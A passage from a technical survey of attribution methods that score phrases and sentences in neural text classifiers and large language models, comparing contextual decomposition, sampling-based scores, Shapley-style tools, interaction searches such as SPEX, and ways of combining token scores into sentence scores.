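Different sets of cross-terms can answer different questions. One of their sets counted only the network's biases and starting state as the "phrase". It helped them show that their language model treats singular as the default, because plural verbs depended strongly on the subject and singular verbs did not. Being able to choose the set is useful for studying a network, but someone who reports a single phrase score has to justify that choice on grounds other than the mathematics.

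### Building a hierarchy of phrases

Even a 20-word sentence has too many phrases to read. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, proposed agglomerative contextual decomposition, which selects the phrases to show. It works upwards from single words:

1. Score every word with contextual decomposition and put the words in a queue, highest first.
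2. Take the groups whose priority is close to the highest and add them to the hierarchy. A parameter, set to 90 for text, controls how close they must be.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word, and return the longer phrases to the queue. The priority of each is its own score minus the score of the group it extends.
4. Repeat until the hierarchy includes every word.

In one example, an LSTM wrongly labelled a review positive. The hierarchy showed "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, and the score became positive only when the two joined. Singh and colleagues suggest that the LSTM had learned a false positive interaction between them. To show this, the joint score would have to exceed the sum of the two separate scores, because strong praise can outweigh mild criticism and make the joint score positive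 without any interaction.

The priority in step 3 has a similar weakness. It subtracts the score of the old group but not the score of the added word, so a strongly positive neighbour gets a high priority even if it doesn't interact with the group.

The algorithm works with any method for scoring groups. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) contrasts it with HEDGE, which builds its hierarchy in the opposite direction, from the whole text down to smaller parts.

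Singh and colleagues also changed the rules for layers, because a direct extension of the LSTM rules worked badly on deep image networks. The heat maps were noisy, and some irrelevant areas got very large scores. They made two changes:

- **Biases.** In a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, the phrase now receives a share of the bias in proportion to the size of its own contribution:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b$$

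- **ReLU.** The phrase receives what the function would return for the phrase part alone, $\beta' = \text{ReLU}(\beta)$, and the remainder receives the difference from the actual output.

If the phrase contributes 2 to a ReLU and the context contributes −3, the output is 0. The new rule assigns 2 to the phrase and −2 to the remainder, while averaging over orders would assign 1 and −1. The new rule therefore credits the phrase with evidence that the context has completely cancelled. Singh and colleagues found that the two changes made little difference on the small film-review LSTM.

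### Two requirements, and why the older methods fail one

According to Jin and colleagues, phrase scores must meet two requirements for a hierarchy to show how phrases combine. *Non-additivity* means that a phrase's score should not be the sum of its words' scores. *Context independence* means that a phrase should get the same score whatever words surround it.

Non-additivity should require only that a phrase's score be able to differ from the sum of its words' scores. Requiring the two to always differ is too strong, because if a model has no interactions between words, the sum is correct and a good method should return it.

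Context independence is easier to justify when phrase scores are arranged in a hierarchy, which shows the interaction between two phrases as the score of the joined phrase minus the two separate scores. In the earlier example, the model's only interaction between "not" and "very good" was −3.6. The stand-alone effects are −1.1 for the whole text, −0.5 for "not" and 3.0 for "very good", so the hierarchy correctly shows −3.6. The corresponding deletion effects are −1.1, −4.1 and −0.6, so the hierarchy would show +3.6 and present the negation as reinforcement. The sign is wrong because both separate deletion effects already include the interaction, and subtracting them removes it twice.

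Contextual decomposition breaks this requirement when it linearises an activation function, because the calculation includes the context's actual contribution. In the gate example, "good" gets 0.355 after "not" and 0.511 after a word that contributes nothing. The agglomerative version breaks the requirement because the phrase's share of the bias depends on how much the context contributes. If the bias is 0.4 and the phrase contributes 1 to a layer, the phrase's share is 0.1 when the context contributes 3, and the full 0.4 when the context contributes nothing.

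### Sampling the context

Jin and colleagues define a phrase's context-independent importance as its average deletion effect over all texts that contain it:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus p)\,\big|\, p \subseteq x\bigr]$$

One could estimate this from every occurrence of the phrase in the training data, but a long phrase often doesn't occur there at all. Their *sampling and occlusion* algorithm generates the contexts instead:

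1. Train a language model on the classifier's training texts.
2. Remove the $N$ words next to the phrase, and let the language model fill the gaps in $K$ different ways, given the phrase and the rest of the sentence.
3. Run the classifier on each new text, with the phrase and with padding in its place.
4. Average the differences:

$$\phi(p) = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(k)} \setminus p)\bigr]$$

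They used $K = 20$ samples and $N = 10$ neighbouring words, as a compromise between computation and quality. With these settings, scoring one phrase takes 40 runs of the classifier, and scoring all 210 phrases in a 20-word sentence takes 8,400, in addition to the language model's computation. The algorithm doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

For "very good", suppose one sampled context in ten contains "not" and the other sampled words don't interact with the phrase. The score is $0.9 \times 3.0 + 0.1 \times (-0.6) = 2.64$. If the sampler also puts "good" after "not" one time in ten, "not" scores −0.86, and the measured interaction between "not" and "very good" is −2.88 instead of −3.6. Sampling therefore gets the sign of the interaction right but understates its size.

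The score is only approximately independent of context. Words outside the window stay in place, and the language model conditions on them when it fills the gaps, so the same phrase can still get different scores in two reviews. With $N = 10$, this matters mostly in long texts.

*Sampling and contextual decomposition* applies the same idea inside the network. It records the input $h^{(k)}$ to each activation function for every sampled context, and defines the phrase's part of the output as

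$$\beta' = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[\text{act}(h^{(k)}) - \text{act}(h^{(k)} - \beta)\bigr]$$

For a product of two signals, it removes the phrase's part of each signal and averages the change in the product. This average includes the cross-terms between the phrase and the sampled context, which the original method discards.

Sampling and contextual decomposition averages at every activation function and passes on only the average, so its score can differ from that of sampling and occlusion. In the gate example, with "not" in one context out of ten and neutral contexts otherwise, the average deletion effect on the product is 0.470, while sampling and contextual decomposition gives 0.467. The gap is small for one product, but a deep network has many products in sequence. In transformers, Jin and colleagues also avoided decomposing softmax functions.

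Both algorithms also replace the phrase with padding, which leaves an unnatural sentence when the phrase is long, even if the sampled context is natural. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) raises the same concern about occlusion in general, and therefore combines occlusion with a language model. Jin and colleagues considered sampling a replacement for the phrase as well, but found no evidence that it improved their results.

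### Feeding the phrase to the model alone

Running the model on the phrase alone and taking its output as the score also makes the score independent of context, with much less computation. Jin and colleagues call this "Direct Feed" and remark that earlier work had neglected it. For BERT, they keep the full text but block attention to every token except those in the phrase and the special token whose final vector the classifier uses.

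Running the model on a phrase alone takes one run per phrase. The raw output includes whatever the model predicts for an empty baseline input, so a classifier that leans positive by default makes every phrase look more positive than it is. Subtracting the baseline output gives the phrase's stand-alone effect, which satisfies context independence exactly.

The objection to Direct Feed is that a classifier trained on full reviews may behave strangely on fragments. To show this, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on its usual data plus isolated words with reversed labels. The LSTM remained as accurate as before on real sentences, but its Direct Feed scores for single words now had a correlation of −0.38 with the coefficients of a simple linear model. The correlations for both sampling algorithms stayed above 0.60.

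The experiment shows that a model's behaviour on fragments can be a poor guide to its behaviour on sentences. The Direct Feed scores were still faithful to this LSTM, which did treat an isolated "good" as negative. They mislead only if a reader takes them to describe what "good" does inside a review. An ordinary model isn't trained on deliberately reversed labels, but its behaviour on fragments may still be arbitrary, and this is hard to detect without also testing the phrase in full sentences.

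### One sentence, or the model in general

The sampling algorithms solve the problem of fragments, but a score averaged over 20 invented contexts describes how the model generally treats a phrase. A user who asks why a model rejected a particular review usually wants to know about the words in that review. In the example, "very good" scores 2.64, but deleting it from "not very good" raises the logit by 0.6.

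Jin and colleagues accept this description. They write that context independence turns hierarchical explanation into a "global" problem, one about the model's average behaviour. They argue, however, that the hierarchy ties the explanation back to the individual prediction. Unlike word-level local methods, it can show how phrases combine, and people rated its explanations more highly. Jin and colleagues add that users can combine global and local methods.

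The reply's point about the hierarchy is sound. As phrases join, less context remains to sample, until the phrase is the whole sentence. A reader who sees +2.64 for "very good" and −1.1 for "not very good" learns that "not" reversed the praise in this sentence. But this works only if the reader is shown the hierarchy. A list of top-scoring phrases, or a single highlighted phrase, omits the information that made the explanation local. The human ratings are evidence of plausibility, and people may well prefer the general meaning of a phrase to its effect in an unusual sentence.

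For some purposes, the user wants the general behaviour. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) used sampling and occlusion to check whether a BERT classifier was too sensitive to the names of social groups. It averaged each word's scores over a test set and listed the words with the highest averages. Averaging over contexts suits this check because a group's name should not suggest hate speech across ordinary contexts. *AutoTriggER* (2021) used the same algorithm on phrases from a sentence's parse tree to find clues that a nearby word names a person or organisation, and these clues were meant to be useful in other sentences as well.

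### Extensions to transformers

Most of this work used LSTMs or BERT, and the decompositions had to change for transformers. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions from a "query" and a "key" vector, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average "value" vectors. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, split all of these into a phrase part and a remainder:

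$$\beta_{\text{weights}} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{key}}^\top \beta_{\text{query}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{out}} = \beta_{\text{weights}}\,\beta_{\text{value}}$$

The remainder is the actual output minus $\beta_{\text{out}}$. This follows the ReLU rule, since it computes what the layer would output for the phrase part alone.

A softmax always returns weights that add up to 1, so the phrase part gets a full set of weights even if most of the attention went to the context. Suppose a position attends to one token in the phrase and one outside it, with actual scores of 0 and 2. The network gives the phrase token a weight of 0.12, but if the phrase part of both scores is 0, the rule gives it a weight of 0.5. The rule then credits the phrase with about four times as much of the token's value vector as the network passed on, and subtracts the difference from the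 remainder.

Hsu and colleagues used the method, called CD-T, for the new purpose of finding circuits, the sets of attention heads responsible for a behaviour. The "phrase" in their experiments is therefore the output of a head. They measured a head's relevance to other parts of the network by the size of $\beta$, ignoring its sign. CD-T recovered known circuits well, in seconds rather than hours, but this is little evidence that it would give the right sign for a phrase in the input.

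*Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) treats the attention weights and layer-normalisation scaling factors as constants. If the network's activation function is ReLU, each unit is also either on or off for a given input, so the whole transformer becomes a linear function of its token vectors and biases. Each token's contribution is its term in that function.

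They require *group additivity*, which means that the score of two groups together must equal the sum of their separate scores. They prove that this is equivalent to giving a group the same score however the rest of the input is divided. A phrase's score is therefore the sum of its parts' scores, which by design fails Jin and colleagues' non-additivity requirement. Like REAT, their method holds the gates fixed and traces the signal.

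The inputs determine which units are on, and therefore which biases get through, so Yang and colleagues assign this part of the biases' contribution to the input groups. Dividing it in proportion to the groups' signed contributions preserves additivity, but groups contributing 3 and −2.9 would get shares of 30 and −29. Dividing it in proportion to absolute size gives shares of 0.51 and 0.49 but breaks additivity. The version they tested switches to absolute size when the contributions nearly cancel, so it is not exactly additive. Their strictly additive version uses signed shares throughout.

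To justify holding attention constant, they compared the gradients that reach the input along different paths. In sentiment classification, the gradient through the attention weights and scaling factors was less than a ten-thousandth of the gradient through the other path. In translation it was about 15%, so the assumption is less safe there. Even the small figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gradient measures the response to a tiny change, and attention weights that barely respond to one can still shift a great deal when a whole phrase is removed.

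On short film-review sentences, the method took 0.06 seconds, compared with 2.30 for agglomerative contextual decomposition, which failed on longer reviews because rounding errors accumulated. But the method requires the model's activation function to be ReLU or similarly piecewise linear. RoBERTa, the BERT variant tested, uses a smoother function, so the researchers replaced it and fine-tuned the model again. This doesn't help someone who must explain an existing model's decision, because the changes produce a different model.

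### What people use in 2025 and 2026

Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, describe a shift away from decompositions like these, because users often have no access to a model's internals. The replacements alter the input and observe the output. CafGa itself lets a user mark phrases in a prompt and treats each phrase as one player in a Shapley calculation:

1. The user divides the text into segments that don't overlap, and defines a yes-or-no test for the answer.
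2. The tool removes random sets of segments and asks the model for ten responses to each altered text.
3. The share of responses that pass the test is the output to explain.
4. A weighted linear regression estimates each segment's Shapley value.

In their example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Sentence scores identified the two relevant sentences, but not the relevant facts within them. The user then split out phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", which received high scores.

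Like other Shapley values for phrases, these scores needn't match the effect of deleting the phrase, and they depend on how the user divides the rest of the text. Since segments can't overlap, one explanation cannot score both "very good" and "not very good". The standard setting allows $2n + 2048$ altered texts for $n$ segments, so generating ten responses to each can take more than 20,000 calls. In interactive use, the tool limits the number to keep the wait reasonable. Users may also adjust the segments until the explanation looks right, so Boyle and colleagues display a removal test next to the scores.

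For users who don't know in advance which phrases matter, SPEX and ProxySPEX search for interactions. In ProxySPEX, Butler starts by masking random sets of words and recording the model's output. A set of decision trees learns to predict these outputs, and the method converts the trees into a sum of terms $F(T)$, one for each set of words $T$. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tests. The predicted output when only the words in $S$ remain is

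$$\hat f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

From this sum one can work out both direct measurements for any phrase $A$, without running the model again:

$$\text{deletion: } \sum_{|T \cap A|\ \text{odd}} 2(-1)^{|T|} F(T) \qquad \text{stand-alone: } \sum_{|T \cap A|\ \text{odd}} -2F(T)$$

Both use the terms that share an odd number of words with the phrase, and they differ only in the signs of terms with an even number of words.

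For a 256-word review, the largest setting that Butler tested takes 16,384 model runs. The same runs cover every phrase, but the trees learn from texts with about half the words masked, so they may predict badly when only one short phrase is missing or present. Important phrases are worth checking by running the model itself. Kang and colleagues add that SPEX can fail when the model has many interactions, and that reading the interactions takes time.

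People have more reason to score larger units when prompts are long. *AttriBoT* (2024) saves time by removing whole paragraphs first, then scoring sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. It assumes that the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences. This assumption fails when facts are repeated. If two paragraphs state the same fact, the method may discard both.

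Sengupta and colleagues score a group by the information it adds once the rest of the prompt is known, which is the reverse of context independence. Their formula reveals the members of the group one at a time:

$$\Phi_g = \sum_k I\bigl(Y;\, c_{i_k} \,\big|\, C_{-g},\, c_{g,<k}\bigr)$$

Here $Y$ is the model's next token, $C_{-g}$ is the prompt outside the group, and $c_{g,<k}$ is the part of the group already revealed. Two copies of a fact get zero each when scored separately but full credit when scored as one group, because the first copy revealed adds the information. The score is never negative, so it can't show whether a passage made a particular answer more or less likely.

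Researchers haven't settled on direct scoring. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores sentences instead of tokens, while *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) still builds sentence scores from token scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the choice of unit as an open difficulty for large language models and notes that hierarchical methods require users to choose the level of detail in advance. Contextual decomposition is now used mainly as CD-T. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) include CD-T and SPEX among the current methods they assess, and argue that such methods need evidence from many tasks rather than a few persuasive examples. Yu also helped develop the original contextual decomposition method.

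### Choosing a method

The costs in the table are for one phrase unless it says otherwise.

| Question | Method | Runs of the model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the phrase do to this output? | Delete the phrase | 2 | The remaining text may be unnatural |
| How does the model treat the phrase by itself? | Feed the phrase alone and subtract the baseline | 2 | The model may behave oddly on fragments |
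| How does the model usually treat the phrase? | Sampling and occlusion | 40, plus a language model | The average can have the wrong sign for this text |
| What share of this output belongs to each phrase? | Shapley values with phrases as players | Up to thousands for the text | Shares depend on how the user divides the text |
| Which words act together? | ProxySPEX | Thousands for the text | The fit may be poor for nearly complete texts |
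| How does an LSTM carry the phrase's evidence? | Contextual decomposition | About 1 | The score depends on a choice of cross-terms |

The four-run check, which works on any model that accepts altered input, is a good place to start for a decision about one text. If the stand-alone effect looks odd, sampled contexts can help distinguish a real effect of the context from strange behaviour on a fragment. A hierarchy meant to show interactions should use stand-alone or sampled scores, because deletion effects can reverse the sign of the interaction at a join.

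## From tokens to sentences in large language models

A classifier gives one output for a text, so only the sum over the words of a phrase needs checking. A large language model usually answers with a sequence of tokens. To measure how much a retrieved passage contributed to an answer, people often add token scores over both the passage and the answer. The sum over the passage is not guaranteed to be exact, even when the sum over the answer is.

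### Adding over the answer

A language model writes an answer $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt $x$ and on the answer so far. The answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose that removing a passage from the prompt changes the log-probabilities of a three-token answer from −0.1, −0.2 and −0.1 to −0.1, −2.3 and −0.4. The deletion effects on the three tokens are 0, 2.1 and 0.3, which add up to 2.4. The log-probability of the whole answer falls by the same amount, from −0.4 to −2.8. This equality holds however strongly the answer's tokens depend on one another, because each token's log-probability is already conditioned on the previous tokens.

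With gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values, a word's score for a sum of outputs is the sum of its scores for each output. Scores for the probabilities of an answer's tokens don't add up to scores for the answer's probability, because token probabilities are multiplied. The tokens' raw logits don't add up to the answer's log-probability either. The sums also stop matching if an analyst takes absolute values or discards negative scores before adding. Dividing by the length of the answer is harmless because it rescales all the scores equally, as when Kang and colleagues explain the average log-probability per token.

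Summing over the answer's tokens requires keeping the answer fixed. The analyst runs the model on the altered prompt and measures the probability of the original answer. CafGa, the tool that lets users mark phrases in a prompt, instead has the model write new responses and counts how many pass a test. This captures cases where removing text changes the answer from the first word, which scoring a fixed answer misses. But the new responses have different tokens, so there is no common list of tokens to sum over.

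Even in an exact sum, opposing effects on different tokens can cancel out. For example, a passage might raise the log-probability of a name in the answer by 2 and lower that of a date by 2, for a total of zero. Someone who wants to know where the date came from should explain only the date's tokens.

### What stays fixed

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that token scores have no definite meaning until the analyst specifies the quantity to explain, the output, the generation process, what stays fixed, and which parts of the text can receive a score. Fixed text remains in the model's input but gets no score.

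In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When the model predicts "noir", its input includes the three French words it has already written. If these words can receive scores, they get most of the credit, because they make an adjective likely. If they stay fixed, the credit goes mainly to "black". The sum over the answer applies when an analyst instead explains the whole French sentence from the prompt.

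Nguyen warns of a misreading called the *self-attribution fallacy*. When the scores for an invented fact in a summary fall mostly on the summary's preceding words, an analyst may wrongly conclude that the source document played no part. The scores only show which text helped predict the next token, given everything already written. To find the part of the document behind the invented fact, the analyst has to hold the earlier words of the summary constant and score the document alone.

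Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small language model, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution score, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no content. When Nguyen held the earlier words fixed, nearly half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed on average.

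These percentages are based on sums of absolute values, so a part of the prompt whose tokens push in opposite directions can have a large share even when its signed sum is near zero. The 25% for the question therefore does not estimate the effect of deleting it.

Prompt tokens also rank differently depending on whether the attributions explain the logit or the log-probability of the same answer token. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57, so an analyst who wants the exact sum over the answer can't substitute logit scores for log-probability scores.

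The experiment also revealed a problem with completeness. On a mixture-of-experts model like OLMoE, even the sum over the entire input can be badly wrong. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the output jumps when the router switches between them. Integrated gradients relies on slopes, so it misses these jumps. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of all token scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change. Keeping the router's choices fixed reduced the gap to 17%.

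### Combining the tokens of a sentence

Adding up the token scores of an input sentence has all the difficulties of adding up word scores for a phrase. Some systems instead use the mean, the maximum, or the share of tokens above a threshold. These rules can rank sentences differently even when there are no interactions between tokens. For example, if one sentence has 3 tokens that score 0.30 each and another has 20 that score 0.06 each, the second has the higher sum (1.20 versus 0.90) but the lower mean and maximum (0.06 versus 0.30).

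| Rule | Short sentence | Long sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Share of tokens above 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| Share of tokens above 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

If the scores are accurate and the tokens do not interact, deleting the long sentence lowers the output more than deleting the short one, so the sum ranks the sentences correctly by deletion effect. The mean measures how concentrated the effect is, which is useful for choosing a short extract to show a reader, but it also changes with the number of words that have no effect. Adding 12 neutral tokens to the short sentence would leave its deletion effect at 0.90 but reduce its mean from 0.30 to 0.06.

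The maximum finds sentences with at least one important token but ignores the other tokens. With average scores of 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word, "not good" has a sum of 1.1 and a maximum of 2.5. A threshold rule ignores how far a token's score is from the threshold, and the last two rows of the table show how much the result can depend on the chosen threshold.

The best argument for the mean is that errors can accumulate in a sum. Suppose the 20 tokens in a sentence have no effect, but their scores vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the analyst keeps the signs, most errors cancel and the sum is typically within about 0.27 of zero. If the analyst adds absolute values, the expected total is about 0.96, which makes this long, irrelevant sentence look more important than the short one in the table. Keeping the signs is a better remedy than dividing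 by length, at least for someone who wants the deletion effect.

None of these rules can recover an interaction that the token scores don't contain. Suppose a fact appears in two sentences, and deleting any single token from either has no effect. Every token in them then scores zero under occlusion, so each sentence also scores zero under all four rules.

### Two published rules

CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, uses the mean. It builds sentence scores in four steps:

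1. A method such as integrated gradients scores all the earlier tokens, in the prompt and the answer, for each generated token. This gives a table with one row per generated token.
2. CAGE splits the prompt and the answer into sentences. For each pair of an earlier sentence and a generated sentence, it averages the corresponding block of the table.
3. It sets negative averages to zero and scales each row to add up to 1.
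4. It passes the credit that went to generated sentences back to the prompt. If $A$ is the table from step 3, the result is $A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}$.

For example, suppose the final sentence of an answer takes 20% of its score from prompt sentence P and 80% from an earlier sentence of the answer. That earlier sentence takes 30% of its score from P and 70% from prompt sentence Q. CAGE gives P a share of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and Q the remaining 0.56. A method that discards the scores of generated text would give Q nothing. CAGE avoids the self-attribution fallacy in another way, by tracing the earlier words back to the prompt.

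The averaging in step 2 favours short prompt sentences. Step 3 cancels the length of the generated sentence, which is the same for every block in a row, but not the length of the prompt sentence. If the two sentences from the table above were the only sources, CAGE would give the short one 83% of the credit and the long one 17%. Summing would give them 43% and 57%. When CAGE uses deletion instead of gradients, it removes whole sentences and doesn't average over their tokens. So the gradient and deletion versions treat length differently, although their sentence scores are on the same scale.

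On arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, CAGE did better than adding up the direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, measured by the proportion of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. This suggests that tracing credit through the reasoning helps to locate the relevant sentences, but an even distribution needn't match their effects in the model. Step 3 also prevents CAGE from showing that a sentence counted against the answer. The experiments test CAGE without the clipping and scaling in that step, but they don't compare the mean with a sum or a maximum.

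*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) presents LoDIT, a method that marks each document in the prompt with a label such as "AA" and reads the label's logit whenever the model generates a token. LoDIT cites a document for a sentence of the answer if the logit of the document's label is above 3 for more than 75% of the sentence's tokens.

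They also tried the maximum and the mean. The table shows results using their best way of marking documents. The score, from 0 to 100, averages the quality of the answers, the citations and the decisions about when to refuse.

| Question set | Threshold | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 70.86 | 67.76 | 69.31 |
| QAMPARI | 47.60 | 47.27 | 45.55 |
| ELI5 | 48.94 | 46.65 | 46.98 |

The threshold scored higher than the mean each time, though by small margins, and the mean was occasionally slightly better with other ways of marking documents. Lowering the required share of tokens from 75% to 25% reduced the score by at most 3.4%.

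This comparison doesn't show how to combine the tokens of an input sentence, because LoDIT combines tokens of the answer and Albarede and colleagues didn't test the sum. They had fine-tuned the model to give a label a logit of 4 if the reference answer cited the document and 2 if the document was present but not cited, so the logits are learned predictions of good citations. Whether a document supports a statement is a different question from whether the model's output would change without that document.

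No published study appears to compare all four rules, applied to input tokens, with the effects of deleting the same sentences. The comparison would take little compute, since measuring the deletion effects of 20 sentences takes 21 runs of the model.

### Treating sentences as units

If measuring sentences directly costs so little, there is often no need to start from tokens. Three systems score larger units from the start.

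ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes random sets of sentences from the context and records the probability of the original answer each time. It then fits a linear model with one coefficient per sentence, as Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *TokenShapley*. A penalty in the fit sets many coefficients to zero, so when only a few sentences matter, the method can need fewer runs than there are sentences.

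Each coefficient in such a fit is roughly the average effect of adding its sentence to a random selection of the others. The method scores the sentence directly, without dividing it into tokens. But adding the coefficients of several sentences to score a paragraph raises the same problem as adding token scores to score a sentence.

MExGen, also from 2024, reduces the number of runs. As Boyle and colleagues describe it, the method first scores coarse units such as paragraphs, then splits only the highest-scoring one into smaller units. With 10 paragraphs of 10 sentences each, deleting each sentence in turn takes 101 runs, while deleting each paragraph and then each sentence of the top paragraph takes 21. Boyle and colleagues point out that this can miss important text in the other paragraphs. For example, a paragraph with one sentence that strongly supports the answer and one that strongly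 opposes it can score close to zero, so the method never examines either sentence.

CafGa lets the user choose the units. Its Shapley estimates can take over 20,000 calls to the model. Even 10 segments take 10,240 calls, because each of the 1,024 possible altered prompts needs ten responses. Scoring the original answer after deleting each of 20 segments, one at a time, would take only 21 runs.

Boyle and colleagues tested CafGa with six people who had machine learning experience and four who did not. The novices rated its ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for the experienced users, but both groups said it helped them understand the model. Four other experts then chose the most helpful explanation from sets of three. They preferred the explanations that users had made with CafGa in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28%, and those of an automatic Shapley method in 8%.

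Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small. It also measured plausibility, because the experts judged which explanation best informed them about the model's logic but had no independent way to check that logic.

CafGa displays a fidelity score, which measures how quickly the answer changes as the highest-scoring text is removed. In the restaurant example, fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96 when the user divided the sentences into phrases. Some of that gain may come from the shorter units. If a 5-word phrase inside a 25-word sentence decides the answer, removing the phrase changes the answer after 5 words instead of 25, even when both explanations score their units correctly.

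A single score for a sentence doesn't show which part of the sentence mattered. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends a drug using a medical database. Its response mentions both migraine frequency and liver toxicity, and a user may want the evidence for each. They therefore go back to attributing individual tokens. On two datasets, they report 11–23% better accuracy than earlier methods at finding the source of particular tokens.

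But TokenShapley's scores explain a simpler model than the language model. For each answer token, TokenShapley finds the places in the context where the preceding text is most similar to the text before the answer token, and predicts the next token by a vote among the tokens at those places. The Shapley values are exact for this vote, and a context token can score above zero only if it is identical to the answer token. The method therefore suits numbers and names copied from a source, but it can't give a positive score to a "not" that reversed the answer, unless the answer token is also "not".

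A compromise that needs fewer model runs is to score whole sentences first, then delete individual phrases from the few sentences that matter. Deleting five phrases one at a time adds only five runs.

### Searching for interactions among hundreds of units

Some answers depend on a combination of sentences. Answering a question about a film director's birthplace may require one sentence that identifies the director and another that gives the birthplace. A set of 128 sentences contains 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples, too many to test one by one.

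SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, can search for such combinations among about 1,000 units. Like its successor ProxySPEX, it writes the output as a sum of terms $F(T)$, each of which changes sign whenever one of its units appears or disappears. The search relies on nearly all the terms being close to zero:

1. SPEX runs the model on 256 altered texts, chosen so that a short calculation sorts all the terms into 256 bins and gives the total for each bin. If there are few large terms, most of them have a bin almost to themselves.
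2. It repeats the runs after switching a chosen group of units, which masks those that were present and restores those that were masked. A term changes sign if it has an odd number of units in the group.
3. The pattern of sign changes over many groups reveals which units belong to the term.
4. SPEX sorts the terms into bins in three independent ways. Once it has identified a term, it can subtract that term from the other bins where it occurs, which may leave another term on its own.

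To illustrate step 3, suppose we have seven sentences and switch the groups {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 3, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7} in turn. A term for sentence 5 alone changes sign with the first and third groups but not the second. No other single sentence has that pattern, but the pair {1, 4} does, so SPEX uses more groups to tell them apart. It takes these groups from an error-correcting code, like those that protect messages on a noisy line, and can then identify terms with up to five units despite some noise.

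With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, the number of runs is about

$$3 \times 256 \times 5 \times \log_2 n$$

for $n$ units. This comes to 26,880 runs for 128 sentences and about 38,000 for 1,000. The number grows slowly with the length of the text, but it is large even for a short one. In one question with 128 sentences of context, SPEX ranked the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary as the strongest three-way interaction.

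Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was moving away from the people on the track and there was no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Shapley values gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. A single example can't establish this, but the interaction gives a more specific hypothesis than the two negative scores do, and rewording the puzzle could test it.

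Butler reports that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It takes advantage of the fact that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same units. This is true even when an answer requires two facts together. If the output is 1 when sentences $a$ and $b$ are both present and 0 otherwise, then

$$f = \tfrac14\bigl[1 - (-1)^a - (-1)^b + (-1)^{a+b}\bigr]$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the sentence is present. The two single-sentence terms are as large as the pair term, so a search that starts with single sentences will find a trace of the pair.

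### Passages that repeat each other

The same kind of sum shows why repeated facts are hard to score. If either of two sentences is enough for the answer, the output is

$$f = \tfrac14\bigl[3 - (-1)^a - (-1)^b - (-1)^{a+b}\bigr]$$

Compared with the case where both sentences are necessary, only the constant and the sign of the pair term change. The single-sentence terms are the same, which has the following result for each sentence's score.

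| Score for each sentence | Both necessary | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion effect | 1 | 0 |
| Stand-alone effect | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Linear fit to random deletions | ½ | ½ |
| Deletion effect of both together | 1 | 1 |

Shapley values and linear fits can't distinguish these two situations, although removing one source is safe in only one of them. Deletion effects can distinguish them, but they make each sentence look unimportant when either one alone is sufficient.

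More copies make the linear fit worse. If any one of $k$ copies is sufficient and each sentence is present half the time, a copy makes a difference only when all the others are absent. Its coefficient is therefore $1/2^{k-1}$. With five copies, each coefficient is 0.0625 and their sum is 0.31, although deleting all five lowers the output by 1. The Shapley values are 0.2 each and correctly sum to 1.

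Scoring the copies as a group avoids the problem. Sengupta and colleagues compare the information-based score of a group $g$ with that of one of its members $c_i$:

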